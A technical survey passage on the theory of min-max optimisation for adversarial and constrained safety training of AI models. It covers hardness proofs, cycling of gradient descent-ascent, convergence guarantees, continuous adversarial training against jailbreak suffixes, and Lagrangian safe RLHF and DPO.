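Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, settled the question by proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player picks its own list of numbers between 0 and 1, with no restriction linking the two lists. Their proof does not reproduce the lower bound on queries, so for separate constraints there might still be an algorithm that needs few gradients but a very long computation to decide where to evaluate them.

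### Why plain minimisation is easier

In plain minimisation, the loss measures progress. With L = 1 and a step size of 1, a gradient step from a point where the gradient has length g lowers the loss by at least g²/2. If the loss stays between −1 and 1, the run can take at most 400 steps from points where the gradient is longer than 0.1, because each lowers the loss by at least 0.005. A function that falls at every step is called a potential, and a run that has one cannot cycle.

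In a min-max problem, the model's steps lower the loss f and the adversary's steps raise it, so the loss can return to the same value repeatedly. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate this with long paths on a grid, where each step improves the result of the player who takes it. If both players were minimising the loss, it would fall all along the path, and its value at any point would show how far along the path that point lies. When the players oppose each other, the same few values can repeat on every stretch, and the path can even close into a loop. An End-of-a-Line path can therefore be hidden inside a smooth loss without the loss values revealing where the path leads.

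Bernasconi and Castiglioni relate this to a result by Fearnley and others, that finding a fixed point of gradient descent is complete for CLS, a class contained in PPAD whose problems combine a guaranteed fixed point with a potential. Finding a fixed point of GDA is as hard as any problem in PPAD, so unless the two classes are equal, GDA has no potential of that kind in general.

### How the proof works

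A common way to prove that equilibria are hard to find is to build a game from a function F whose fixed points are hard to find. One player does best by choosing F(y), where y is the other player's choice, and the other does best by copying the first. At equilibrium their choices are equal, so their common choice is a fixed point of F. This doesn't work when the players' goals are exactly opposed, because if one player gains by being close to the other, the other gains by moving away, as with (x − y)². Earlier proofs used the joint constraint to keep the players' choices close together.

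Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode information in the distance between the players. They start from the PPAD-hard problem of assigning 0, 1 or "undefined" to each wire of a circuit with loops so that every gate is satisfied. For each wire, the model and the adversary each choose a block of numbers. The wire's value is 1 if the two blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close. For each wire, the loss contains a term that becomes active when the wire's gate should output 1 and is meant to drive the two blocks apart.

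Each wire also feeds other gates, which gives the players an unwanted incentive to change the distance between their blocks. To counter this, the proof makes many copies of each block and adds to copy i a term Mᵢ times the squared distance, with the weights Mᵢ evenly spaced from negative to positive. The unwanted incentive has the same form, so the two nearly cancel in some copies. This works because the unwanted incentive grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, while the range of the weights grows linearly.

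The other obstacle is that the term cannot drive the blocks apart everywhere. By a fixed-point argument, there is always some point where neither player gains by moving away from the other. The proof therefore uses a term for which any such point gives a solution to a second PPAD-hard problem. Any local min-max point an algorithm finds then gives a solution to the circuit or to the second problem, and either one solves the original End-of-a-Line puzzle.

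### Cycles that contain no solution

*The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows how particular algorithms can fail, which hardness proofs don't describe. With noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink towards zero, GDA, extragradient, optimistic updates and similar methods all come to follow the same continuous motion, in which x moves down its gradient and y moves up its own. If this motion has an attractor, meaning a set that draws in all nearby motion, each method ends up in it with high probability, provided that it starts close enough and its steps are small enough. In plain minimisation every attractor consists of stationary points, but the paper shows that an attractor in a min-max problem may not contain any.

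Their example adds a small term to f = xy, the function on which GDA spirals outwards and extragradient spirals in:

f(x, y) = xy + c(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Here c is a small positive number. The only stationary point is (0, 0). The worst-case loss Φ(x) is lowest at x = 0, where the adversary's best replies are y = 1 and y = −1 and the loss is c/4. In the continuous motion, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x + c(y − y³). Half the squared distance from (0, 0) therefore changes at the rate

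x(−y) + y(x + c(y − y³)) = c(y² − y⁴)

On a circle of radius R around (0, 0), y² averages R²/2 and y⁴ averages 3R⁴/8. The distance from (0, 0) grows when R² is below 4/3 and shrinks when it is above. Any run that doesn't start exactly at (0, 0) ends up circling at a radius of about 1.15.

Now take extragradient with c = 0.1 and step size η = 0.01. Near the centre, the method's inward pull shortens the distance by about 0.005% per step, but the added term lengthens it by about 0.05%. Averaging these effects over each turn gives the following approximate distances from (0, 0):

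| Steps | Starting at distance 0.1 | Starting at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Both runs settle on the same cycle, in which x swings between about −1.1 and 1.1 once every 630 steps or so. The worst-case loss swings with it, between 0.025 and about 2.1, so the quality of the final model depends on when the run stops. After 1,000 steps, the run that started near the centre has made about a turn and a half and has hardly moved outwards, so its record would look much like that of a run circling an ordinary solution.

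Whether the run gets trapped depends on the step size. With η above 0.1, extragradient's inward pull is the stronger effect and the run reaches (0, 0). The theorem covers only small steps, but developers use larger ones when they can.

Changing the algorithm in other ways helps less. The results of Hsieh and colleagues also hold when the adversary takes any fixed number of steps for each step of the model. Jin and colleagues show that as the adversary becomes infinitely faster than the model, the stable resting points of GDA become local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases, but a run may never come to rest. Hsieh and colleagues also tested adaptive methods such as Adam, which developers commonly use for neural networks, and these failed on the example too. Averaging all the iterates would work on this example, because the cycle is symmetric around x = 0, but they show that an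 average can also converge to a point that is not stationary.

In another of their examples, a good solution exists near (0.08, 0.4), but two cycles surround it. The inner cycle repels nearby runs, so a run that starts outside it is very unlikely to reach the solution, and noise can push a run that comes close back out.

Such examples matter because f = xy is a misleading test case. Hsieh and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Mertikopoulos and others, with showing that an extra gradient step stops the cycling on bilinear problems such as f = xy. But adding an arbitrarily small term to the function can undo this fix.

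### From worst cases to training runs

Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no method, including GDA and its relatives, can find an approximate local min-max point of every smooth function in time polynomial in the number of variables, G, L and 1/ε. A proof that adversarial training converges in polynomial time must therefore use some property of the loss beyond smoothness.

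These proofs do not show that training a particular language model is hard. The hard functions encode circuits built to be hard for every algorithm, and nobody has shown that the loss of a language model contains anything similar. Finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function is also NP-hard, yet ordinary training produces useful networks. Adversarial training can likewise lower the worst-case loss without reaching a local min-max point.

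The proof also concerns an accuracy far finer than a training run could aim for. In Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction, even if every other quantity in their formulas were 1, each wire would need 2⁶⁴ copies, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and ε would be 2⁻¹⁴⁰, about 7 × 10⁻⁴³. That is smaller than any number 32-bit arithmetic can store at full precision. A tighter proof might give milder numbers, but the theorem lets ε shrink as the problem grows. Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave open whether the problem stays hard when ε, G and L are all constants, which is closer to a developer's situation. They also leave open the case of very few variables.

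Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that hardness is the underlying reason generative adversarial networks and other adversarial systems are so difficult to train. The theorem is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a badly chosen step size or a weak adversary can cause the same difficulties on an easy problem. Hsieh and colleagues are more cautious. They call it an open question whether the cycles in their examples occur in large-scale training, and they don't claim that cycles are the main cause of failure there.

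The fit of the theory of cycles also depends on the adversary. CAT's adversary starts afresh on each batch, so it is closer to an approximate best reply than to a player that is updated gradually alongside the model. Hsieh and colleagues explicitly exclude algorithms that use best replies. An attacker that is a language model keeps its weights from one update to the next, so it more closely resembles the moving y in their examples. But reinforcement learning with a judge gives it noisier and less accurate gradients than the theorems assume.

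## Proofs that work under extra assumptions

The hardness results do not rule out fast algorithms when the loss has more structure than smoothness. Most proofs that use such structure assume something about the inner problem. If the adversary can always find its best reply, training only has to minimise Φ, the loss under that reply, and the value of Φ measures progress just as the loss does in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of Φ needed for this minimisation.

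### Danskin's theorem

Suppose that the set of permitted attacks is closed and bounded, that f and its gradient in θ change continuously, and that the current weights have a single worst attack δ*. Then

∇Φ(θ) = ∇_θ f(θ, δ*)

where the gradient on the right treats δ* as a constant. A change in θ also moves the worst attack, but f is already at its maximum there, so a small move of δ* makes almost no difference to the loss. For example, if f = θδ − δ²/2, the worst attack is δ* = θ, and Φ = θ²/2 has slope θ. The slope of f in θ is δ, which also equals θ at the worst attack.

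In 2018, Madry and others used this theorem to justify adversarial training of image classifiers. Their method looks for δ by projected gradient ascent, which moves δ back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it, and then updates the weights with δ held fixed. If the ascent finds the single worst attack, the update follows a descent direction for Φ, so a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem would not apply to CAT even if CAT's adversary solved its problem exactly, because the adversary and the model use different losses.

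The result is weaker when several attacks tie for the worst. For example, suppose a model with weights a and b has the loss a + 3δb, where δ lies between −1 and 1, so its worst-case loss is Φ = a + 3|b|. At a = b = 0, every δ is an exact maximiser. If the adversary returns δ = 1, a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.1, −0.3) and raises Φ from 0 to 0.8. If it returns δ = 0, the step lowers Φ to −0.1. Ties are rare at randomly chosen weights, but training tends to produce them because it lowers the loss on the worst attack until it matches the loss on the next worst.

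An approximate maximiser causes a similar problem. Let L limit how fast the gradients of f change. If the adversary returns an attack at distance r from δ*, the model's gradient is off by at most Lr, and a small enough gradient step still lowers Φ as long as Lr is smaller than the length of ∇Φ. The adversary must therefore become more accurate as the model approaches a stationary point. Without concavity, a fairly strong attack can also be far from δ*, which is why training in the role-play game raised Φ.

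### A strongly concave inner problem

Strong concavity rules out distant rival peaks. It means that f curves downwards in δ by at least some μ > 0 everywhere, so each θ has exactly one worst attack. The ratio κ = L/μ, the condition number, measures how hard the inner problem is. Lin and colleagues show that when θ moves by some distance, the worst attack moves by at most κ times that distance. If the model moves slowly enough, an adversary that takes one ascent step per model step can therefore keep up. Their method, two-timescale GDA, uses the step sizes

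η_θ = 1/(16(κ + 1)²L),  η_δ = 1/L

With κ = 10, the adversary's step size is 1,936 times the model's.

The proof tracks the adversary's lag, the squared distance between its current attack and the worst one. With κ = 10 and these step sizes, the lag shrinks by about 4.9% per step, while the model's own move adds an amount proportional to the squared length of ∇Φ. Because η_θ is small, the added lag is too small to cancel the progress the model makes on Φ. Φ can't fall below its minimum, so the gradients along the run can't all stay large. The number of gradient evaluations needed to reach a point where ∇Φ has length at most ε is at most proportional to

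(κ²L(Φ(θ₀) − min Φ) + κL²D²)/ε²

where θ₀ is the starting point and D is the diameter of the set of attacks. Each step needs one gradient for each player, so the number of steps grows in the same way. For small ε, halving ε takes four times as many steps, and so does doubling κ when the first term dominates.

Training on batches makes the gradients noisy, and the count then grows like κ³/ε⁴. The theorem also requires batches of 48,000 examples if the noise has variance 1, κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, whereas CAT uses batches of 64.

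The theorem's guarantee applies to an iterate chosen at random from the run, whereas practitioners, as Lin and colleagues note, usually return one from after the learning curve has mostly flattened. The guarantee also covers only θ. The adversary may still be changing a lot when θ is nearly stationary, so the pair need not be near a saddle point.

Lin and colleagues tested the two-timescale method on logistic regression, with an adversary that reweights the training examples and a small penalty that makes the adversary's problem strongly concave. They measured the gradient of Φ instead of relying on the loss curve. On six datasets, the method reduced this gradient in fewer passes than GDmax, which solves the inner problem before each model step. They chose the ratio of step sizes by trying 10, 100 and 1,000.

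A developer can make any smooth loss strongly concave by subtracting a penalty (γ/2)‖δ‖² with γ greater than L. With γ = 2L, κ is at most 3. But the penalty then outweighs any gain from a shift longer than 2G/γ, where G is an upper bound on the slope of f in δ. Training would therefore prepare the model only for shifts up to that length, even if real attackers could use longer ones.

### When the inner problem is only concave

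If f is concave in δ but not strongly so, the worst attack can jump. With f = θδ and δ between −1 and 1, it is δ = 1 for any positive θ and δ = −1 for any negative θ. The worst-case loss |θ| has a kink at zero, so stationarity here refers to the smoothed version of Φ, the Moreau envelope:

min over w of Φ(w) + L‖w − θ‖²

Here L = 1, and close to zero the envelope equals θ², which has slope 2θ.

This example also shows how θ can settle while δ doesn't. With η_δ = 1 and η_θ = 0.0001, θ stays within about 0.01 of zero once it gets close, so the smoothed gradient is at most about 0.02. But δ keeps swinging between −1 and 1 with a period of about 630 steps. The limits on δ prevent the outward drift that makes GDA diverge on the unbounded version of this game.

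The worst attack can jump when θ changes slightly, so the distance to it is no longer a useful measure of how far the current attack lags behind. Lin and colleagues instead track the exploitability, Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ), which is the gap in loss between the worst attack and the current one. This gap changes gradually as θ does. Their method still works, but far more slowly. The counts below omit constants and logarithms. "Kinked" losses have corners, as in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

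| Loss | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, strongly concave in δ | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Smooth, concave in δ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |
| Kinked, strongly concave in δ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁶ |
| Kinked, concave in δ | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε⁸ |

In the second row, halving ε multiplies the count for exact gradients by 64. The model's step size, η_θ, also has to shrink in proportion to ε⁴. If L, D and the slope of f in θ are all at most 1, an ε of 0.1 requires η_θ to be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

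Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, reduce the cost by tying the model to a slowly moving anchor z. Both players take their steps on

f(θ, δ) + (p/2)‖θ − z‖²

and z then moves a small fraction β of the way towards θ. On f = θδ, the best θ for a given anchor and attack is z − δ/p. Substituting it gives zδ − δ²/(2p), which is strongly concave in δ even though f isn't. This added curvature damps the adversary's swings.

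For general concave problems, smoothed GDA needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. If the adversary only chooses among finitely many losses, such as one for each group of training data, 1/ε² steps are enough, which matches the best possible rate for gradient methods. This faster result assumes that the run stays bounded and that, at every solution, each loss the adversary gives zero weight is strictly below the worst one.

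These counts are not directly comparable with those in the table, because Zhang and colleagues look for a pair (θ, δ) at which both players' gradients are small. Lin and colleagues show that this condition is weaker than the table's. In their conversion, the pair's gradients must be of order ε² to guarantee a smoothed gradient of Φ of about ε. This turns 1/ε⁴ into 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε² into 1/ε⁴, though a more direct proof might give lower counts.

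### Training against a fixed algorithm

An adversary that searches through a deep network rarely has a concave problem. Fiez and colleagues give up on the worst case and assume only that the adversary's algorithm is fixed. The adversary may have several algorithms A₁ to A_k, for example the same ascent method with different starting points, and it uses whichever does best. The model then minimises

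g(θ) = max over i of f(θ, A_i(θ))

averaged over any random choices the algorithms make.

The proof requires each algorithm to be smooth, meaning that a small change in θ causes only a small change in the algorithm's output and in the output's rate of change. After a number of stochastic gradient descent steps on g proportional to 1/ε⁴, at least half of the visited points have a smoothed gradient of at most 2ε. The run cannot cycle because the smoothed value of g falls almost steadily on average. The model doesn't need to update more slowly than the adversary, since the adversary starts afresh each time.

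The gradient of g has two parts. One is the gradient of f with the attack held fixed, which standard adversarial training uses. The other accounts for how the adversary's output changes with θ. By Danskin's theorem, this second part is zero at an exact unique maximum, but it is usually nonzero after ten ascent steps. Fiez and colleagues compute it by differentiating through the adversary's steps, which they estimate at most doubles the computation needed to evaluate g.

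The algorithm can become less smooth as it takes more steps. After T ascent steps of size η on a non-concave loss, the attack can move up to (1 + ηL)^T times as far as θ does. For ten steps, this factor is 2.6 if ηL = 0.1 and 1,024 if ηL = 1. With the other constants set to 1, the bound on the number of training steps is about ten billion times larger in the second case. Fiez and colleagues did not find this exponential growth in experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained for 100 passes with a ten-step adversary, and including the second part of the gradient made the classifier more robust than standard adversarial training did.

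The theorem excludes projection, because an attack that hits the edge of the permitted set changes direction abruptly. It doesn't cover CAT, both because CAT uses projection and because CAT holds the shift fixed during the weight update. A search over text is even further from the theorem's assumptions, since a tiny change in θ can change which token the search picks. However, the theorem makes no assumption about what A maximises, so the two players can use different losses. That mismatch rules out Danskin's theorem for CAT.

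A small g does not imply a small Φ. In the role-play example, the falling loss curve was g(θ) = (1 − θ)². A second algorithm starting from the translation side would have made g equal to Φ.

### Hidden convexity and wide networks

Another approach uses the structure of the networks themselves. A loss can be convex in a network's outputs even though it isn't convex in the weights. For example, the loss of the two-weight detector from earlier, (1 − wv)², is convex in the product wv. The squared length of its gradient is 4(w² + v²) times the loss. As long as w² + v² stays away from zero, the gradient therefore limits how far the loss can be above its minimum, which is called a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Gradient descent can then stall only where the loss is zero. At w = v = 0, however, the gradient is zero but the loss is 1.

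*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) extends this idea to two players, each a network with one hidden layer. The loss must be strongly convex in the model's outputs and strongly concave in the adversary's, and the two may interact only through products of their outputs. The players take turns updating, and the adversary uses a larger step size. If the networks are wide enough and start from suitable random weights, training converges to a saddle point with high probability. The number of steps needed to reach error ε grows only with log(1/ε).

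A wide hidden layer keeps training away from points like w = v = 0. At a wide network's random starting weights, any small change in its outputs can be produced by some change in its weights. The proof shows that the weights don't move far enough during training to leave the region where this holds. It requires a hidden layer whose width grows like n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs per example. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, n³/d is ten million. For plain minimisation, the required width grows only in proportion to n.

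Li and colleagues point out that safety training is convex-concave in the probabilities of the answers, so it has some of this hidden structure. But the proof depends on having many more weights than necessary, while language models have many layers of fixed width and low-rank adaptation restricts how the weights can change. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis say the main gap between their theory and practice is the step from one hidden layer to deep networks. They also assume that a saddle point exists, which they consider a mild assumption because their runs stay in a bounded region. However, a function on a bounded region can lack a saddle point, as (x − y)² does on the unit square.

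A second proof covers attacks on fixed networks. If both networks have random weights and each player chooses only its network's input, alternating steps again reach an approximate saddle point with high probability. This setting is closer to a search over embeddings, but a trained language model doesn't have random weights.

### Proofs on simplified transformers

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models, whereas the proofs so far treat the model as a general function. A transformer computes attention scores that determine how much each part of the input affects the output. The simplified version has a single layer and uses the raw scores, without the softmax function that normally turns them into positive weights adding up to one.

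The model's task is linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N pairs (x, y) with y = w·x for some hidden w, then a new x for which the model must predict y. The adversary appends M more pairs and shifts each of their x values by up to a radius r. These pairs stand for the tokens of an adversarial suffix. The loss is the squared error of the prediction.

Even here the inner maximisation is too complicated to solve, so Fu and colleagues replace the worst-case loss with an upper bound that has an explicit formula. They assume that training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and starts from small, specially structured weights. Under these assumptions, the weights converge to an explicit solution as training time goes to infinity.

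When x is a single number with variance 1, this solution amounts to multiplying the evidence in the prompt by

1/(1 + 2/(N + M) + r²M²/(N + M)²)

With N = M = 20, the factor is about 0.95 for r = 0 and 0.49 for r = 2, so training against the attack makes the model rely less on its prompt.

Fu and colleagues then bound the trained model's error against attack suffixes whose length differs from that of the training suffix. The attack-dependent part of the bound grows like N²M_test²/M_train⁴, where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and in the attack. For fixed N, this term stays constant if the training length grows like the square root of the attack length. For example, if the attack suffix grows from 100 to 400 tokens, the training suffix only has to double.

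The bound is too loose to show that the trained model does better than one that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero. That model's error is half the variance of y, and no suffix can raise it. The bound is at least four times that error. For a language model, the equivalent of always predicting zero would be refusing every request.

Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using low-rank adaptation and GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They attacked the models with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test/M_train on every model. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in all their experiments. It took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was not statistically significant for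 any of the four other suffix attacks. For two of these, training had already reduced success to nearly zero in most cases, which left little variation in the success rate.

These results support training on short suffixes, but they don't show that the square root is correct. Attack success would also correlate with √M_test/M_train if the right ratio were M_test/M_train, because both ratios rise with the attack length and fall with the training length. Training on longer suffixes gave no clear benefit against PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the whole request. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20 tokens, but was 55% after training with 50.

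Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, add an embedding matrix to the same simplified model and let the training adversary shift the embeddings, as in CAT, while the test adversary still alters the inputs. They again replace the loss with an explicit upper bound and analyse gradient flow. Their theorem describes the optimal weights but not how long training takes to reach them. Their bound on the test error falls as the training radius r grows, and they use this to explain why training on embedding shifts protects against attacks written in text. But in their formula for the trained model, for a given embedding matrix, a larger r also shrinks the predictions towards zero, so the bound can improve just because the model uses its prompt less.

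The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. The bound is smallest when none of these values is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance to CAT and called the new method ER-CAT. They tested both methods on six models with a fixed training radius of 0.05. The table gives GCG's success rate and a win rate for usefulness. The win rate is the share of ordinary requests on which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to that of an older model, Davinci003, after adjusting for length.

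| Model | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT kept Vicuna much more useful, but made Llama-3.1 less useful. Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight alone could explain some of the gain in usefulness. When they varied the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0, neither robustness nor usefulness showed a clear trend. They suspect that their optimizer, AdamW, cancels much of the change by rescaling the gradients.

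Neither paper's theory helps predict what a short run achieves. Both describe the end point of training on the simplified model but give no convergence rate, so they don't show how close a model is to that end point after a given number of steps.

### A theorem applied to a real network

Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, state a convergence theorem for AdvCLIP-LoRA, a method that they also run on a large network. The method fine-tunes CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, so that small changes to the image don't mislead it. It trains low-rank matrices A and B on up to 16 labelled images per class. In each iteration, the adversary takes one projected ascent step and the method then updates A and B. Their theorem builds on the analysis of Lin and colleagues and gives a near-stationary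 point of Φ after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². The total number of gradients is proportional to 1/ε⁴ because the batches must grow as ε shrinks.

The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the change δ to the image. Even a linear classifier violates this, because its scores are linear in δ and the usual classification loss is convex in the scores, which makes the loss convex in δ. CLIP is not linear, and its loss may curve downwards in places, but the method doesn't ensure that it does so everywhere. Strong concavity fails if the loss is flat in even one direction of δ.

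The theorem also uses a weaker adversary than standard adversarial training does, because all images share a single δ instead of each having its own. If one change fools the model on half of the images and the opposite change fools it on the other half, choosing δ separately for each image fools the model on all of them, while applying either change to every image fools it on only half.

The theorem also assumes that A and B stay below fixed sizes c_A and c_B throughout training. Any finite run satisfies this for some pair of limits, but the theorem's step size can shrink in inverse proportion to their fourth power. Doubling both limits can then require steps 16 times smaller. The algorithm doesn't enforce the limits, so a developer wouldn't know the right step size in advance.

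Low-rank training adds a further problem, because a point can be stationary for A and B while the gradient in the full weights is still large. For example, if A and B are both zero, their gradients are zero whatever the loss is, because each gradient is multiplied by the other matrix. AdvCLIP-LoRA avoids starting at this point by giving A random values.

Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that their code differs from the algorithm they analyse. The theorem concerns a randomly chosen iterate, but the code keeps the model with the best validation accuracy. The proof also assumes independently drawn batches, whereas the code uses the whole training set in fixed batches in every iteration. On eight image datasets, the method made CLIP considerably more robust to gradient-based attacks without losing much accuracy on unaltered images. This is evidence that the method works, but not that it converges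 in the theorem's sense, which concerns the gradient of Φ.

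## Small adversaries: constraint multipliers and data-group weights

In some language-model training, the adversary chooses only a few numbers, such as the penalty on harmful answers or the weight on each group of training data. The inner problem is then concave, and the developer can often compute the adversary's best response exactly. Minimizing over the model's weights is still difficult because the loss isn't convex in them.

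### A price on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then trains a language model to write answers that score highly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split people's preferences into two scores. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model gives positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. Ideally no answer would have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a limit on every answer, so they limited the average cost instead. Write r(θ) for the average reward and h(θ) for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The problem becomes

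min over θ of max over λ ≥ 0 of −r(θ) + λh(θ)

The adversary chooses only λ, a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily the model is penalized for harm above the limit. λ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while the model meets it.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give some bad answers. If nine answers have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which meets a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit. Later methods, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) surveys, replace the average with stricter conditions, such as a limit that must hold with high confidence.

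Because λ has no upper bound, the worst-case loss Φ is infinite for any model that breaks the limit even slightly. If the developer caps λ at Λ, the adversary's best reply is Λ when h is positive and 0 when it is negative, so

Φ(θ) = −r(θ) + Λ·max(h(θ), 0)

The developer can minimise this directly, without training an adversary. At its minimum, the model exceeds the limit by at most S/Λ, where S is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, since the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any gain in reward. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this kind and trains with a fixed Λ. The bound applies to the best possible policy, which a short run may not reach. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons, but the paper also replaced the cost model, so the comparison doesn't isolate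 the effect of the penalty.

### Answer probabilities and network weights

If training could set the probability of every answer directly, the problem would be easy. The average reward and average cost are both linear in these probabilities. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, with strength β, adds strong curvature. For any fixed λ, as Li and colleagues set out, the best policy then has an explicit formula:

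π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp((reward − λ · cost)/β)

Each λ therefore has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with λ. If some policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), a saddle point exists.

In this setting, a run with the right fixed λ would end at the same policy as a run that adjusted λ during training. Dai and colleagues found that adjusting λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The best fixed weight may lie between two of the values they tried, such as 1 and 2. The network's non-convexity or runs that stopped before settling could also explain the result.

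A network can't produce every distribution of answers, and this limit may remove the saddle point. Suppose a network can behave in only three ways. The table gives the score it maximises, reward − λ · excess cost, at three values of λ.

| Behaviour | Reward | Excess cost | Score, λ = 0.4 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
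| Answer carefully | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Answer everything | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Answering carefully is the best behaviour that meets the limit, but it doesn't have the highest score at any λ. Below λ = 0.5 the model answers everything, which raises λ, and above 0.5 it refuses everything, which lowers λ, so training swings between the two extremes forever. This is harmless if the policy can be a random mixture, because choosing each extreme half the time meets the limit and earns a reward of 0.5, but a developer who deploys the last model gets only one of them.

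The capped penalty avoids the problem here. With Λ = 1, the three behaviours score 0, 0.4 and 0, so the model answers carefully.

### A guarantee for the last model

Even over distributions, only the average of the standard method's iterates is guaranteed to converge. The drift penalty adds curvature in the model, but the loss is linear in λ, so the problem is not strongly convex-strongly concave and the iterates can still rotate as they do for f = xy.

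Li and colleagues counter the rotation with optimistic updates. They prove that the last iterates of both the policy and λ converge at a geometric rate when the updates act directly on answer probabilities. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every possible answer a probability of at least p_min. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, p_min can't exceed about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. Their bound on the best λ depends on p_min only through its logarithm, but with β = 0.1 it is still more than 200 divided by the safe policy's margin below the limit. Actual values of λ are closer to 1.

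For a network, the guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the solution. If the distance to the solution shrinks by a factor ρ per step, the neighbourhood's size is up to 2/(1 − ρ) times the error from a single step, or 200 times for ρ = 0.99. Larger batches reduce the error that comes from sampling. The result also assumes Slater's condition, but that condition alone doesn't ensure that a network has a solution to approach. It holds in the three-behaviour example, where refusing everything meets the limit with room to spare, even though that example has no saddle point.

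Li and colleagues compare the methods on one prompt with two answers, where the model may give the more rewarding answer at most 30% of the time. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6 for both players, the standard method kept oscillating while the optimistic one converged. The step size matters as much as the method here. If both players update simultaneously, the standard method's oscillations die out near the solution when the step size for λ is below β/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.24. They also die out if λ responds to the model's new policy instead of its old one.

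The larger experiment fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights. Li and colleagues set the step size for λ to 0.5, which is 12 to 50 times the values in Safe RLHF. They say they chose aggressive step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better than the standard method on both reward and safety. This shows that the optimistic method tolerates larger steps, but not that the standard method fails at ordinary ones. The experiment also used optimistic updates only for λ, and trained the model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that clips large updates.

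### A model picked at random

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) adds a safety limit. Its algorithm trains a full model for the current multiplier λ, estimates that model's safety cost and adjusts λ. It repeats this K times and returns one of the K models at random.

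The theorem bounds both the lost reward and the excess cost by a term proportional to 1/√K plus an error from limited data. This error is the larger obstacle because it grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt-answer pairs and becomes small only if the data cover those pairs well. The training set has about 27,000 comparisons, which cover a negligible share of the possible answers. Du and colleagues leave neural networks to future work because using them can make the problem non-convex.

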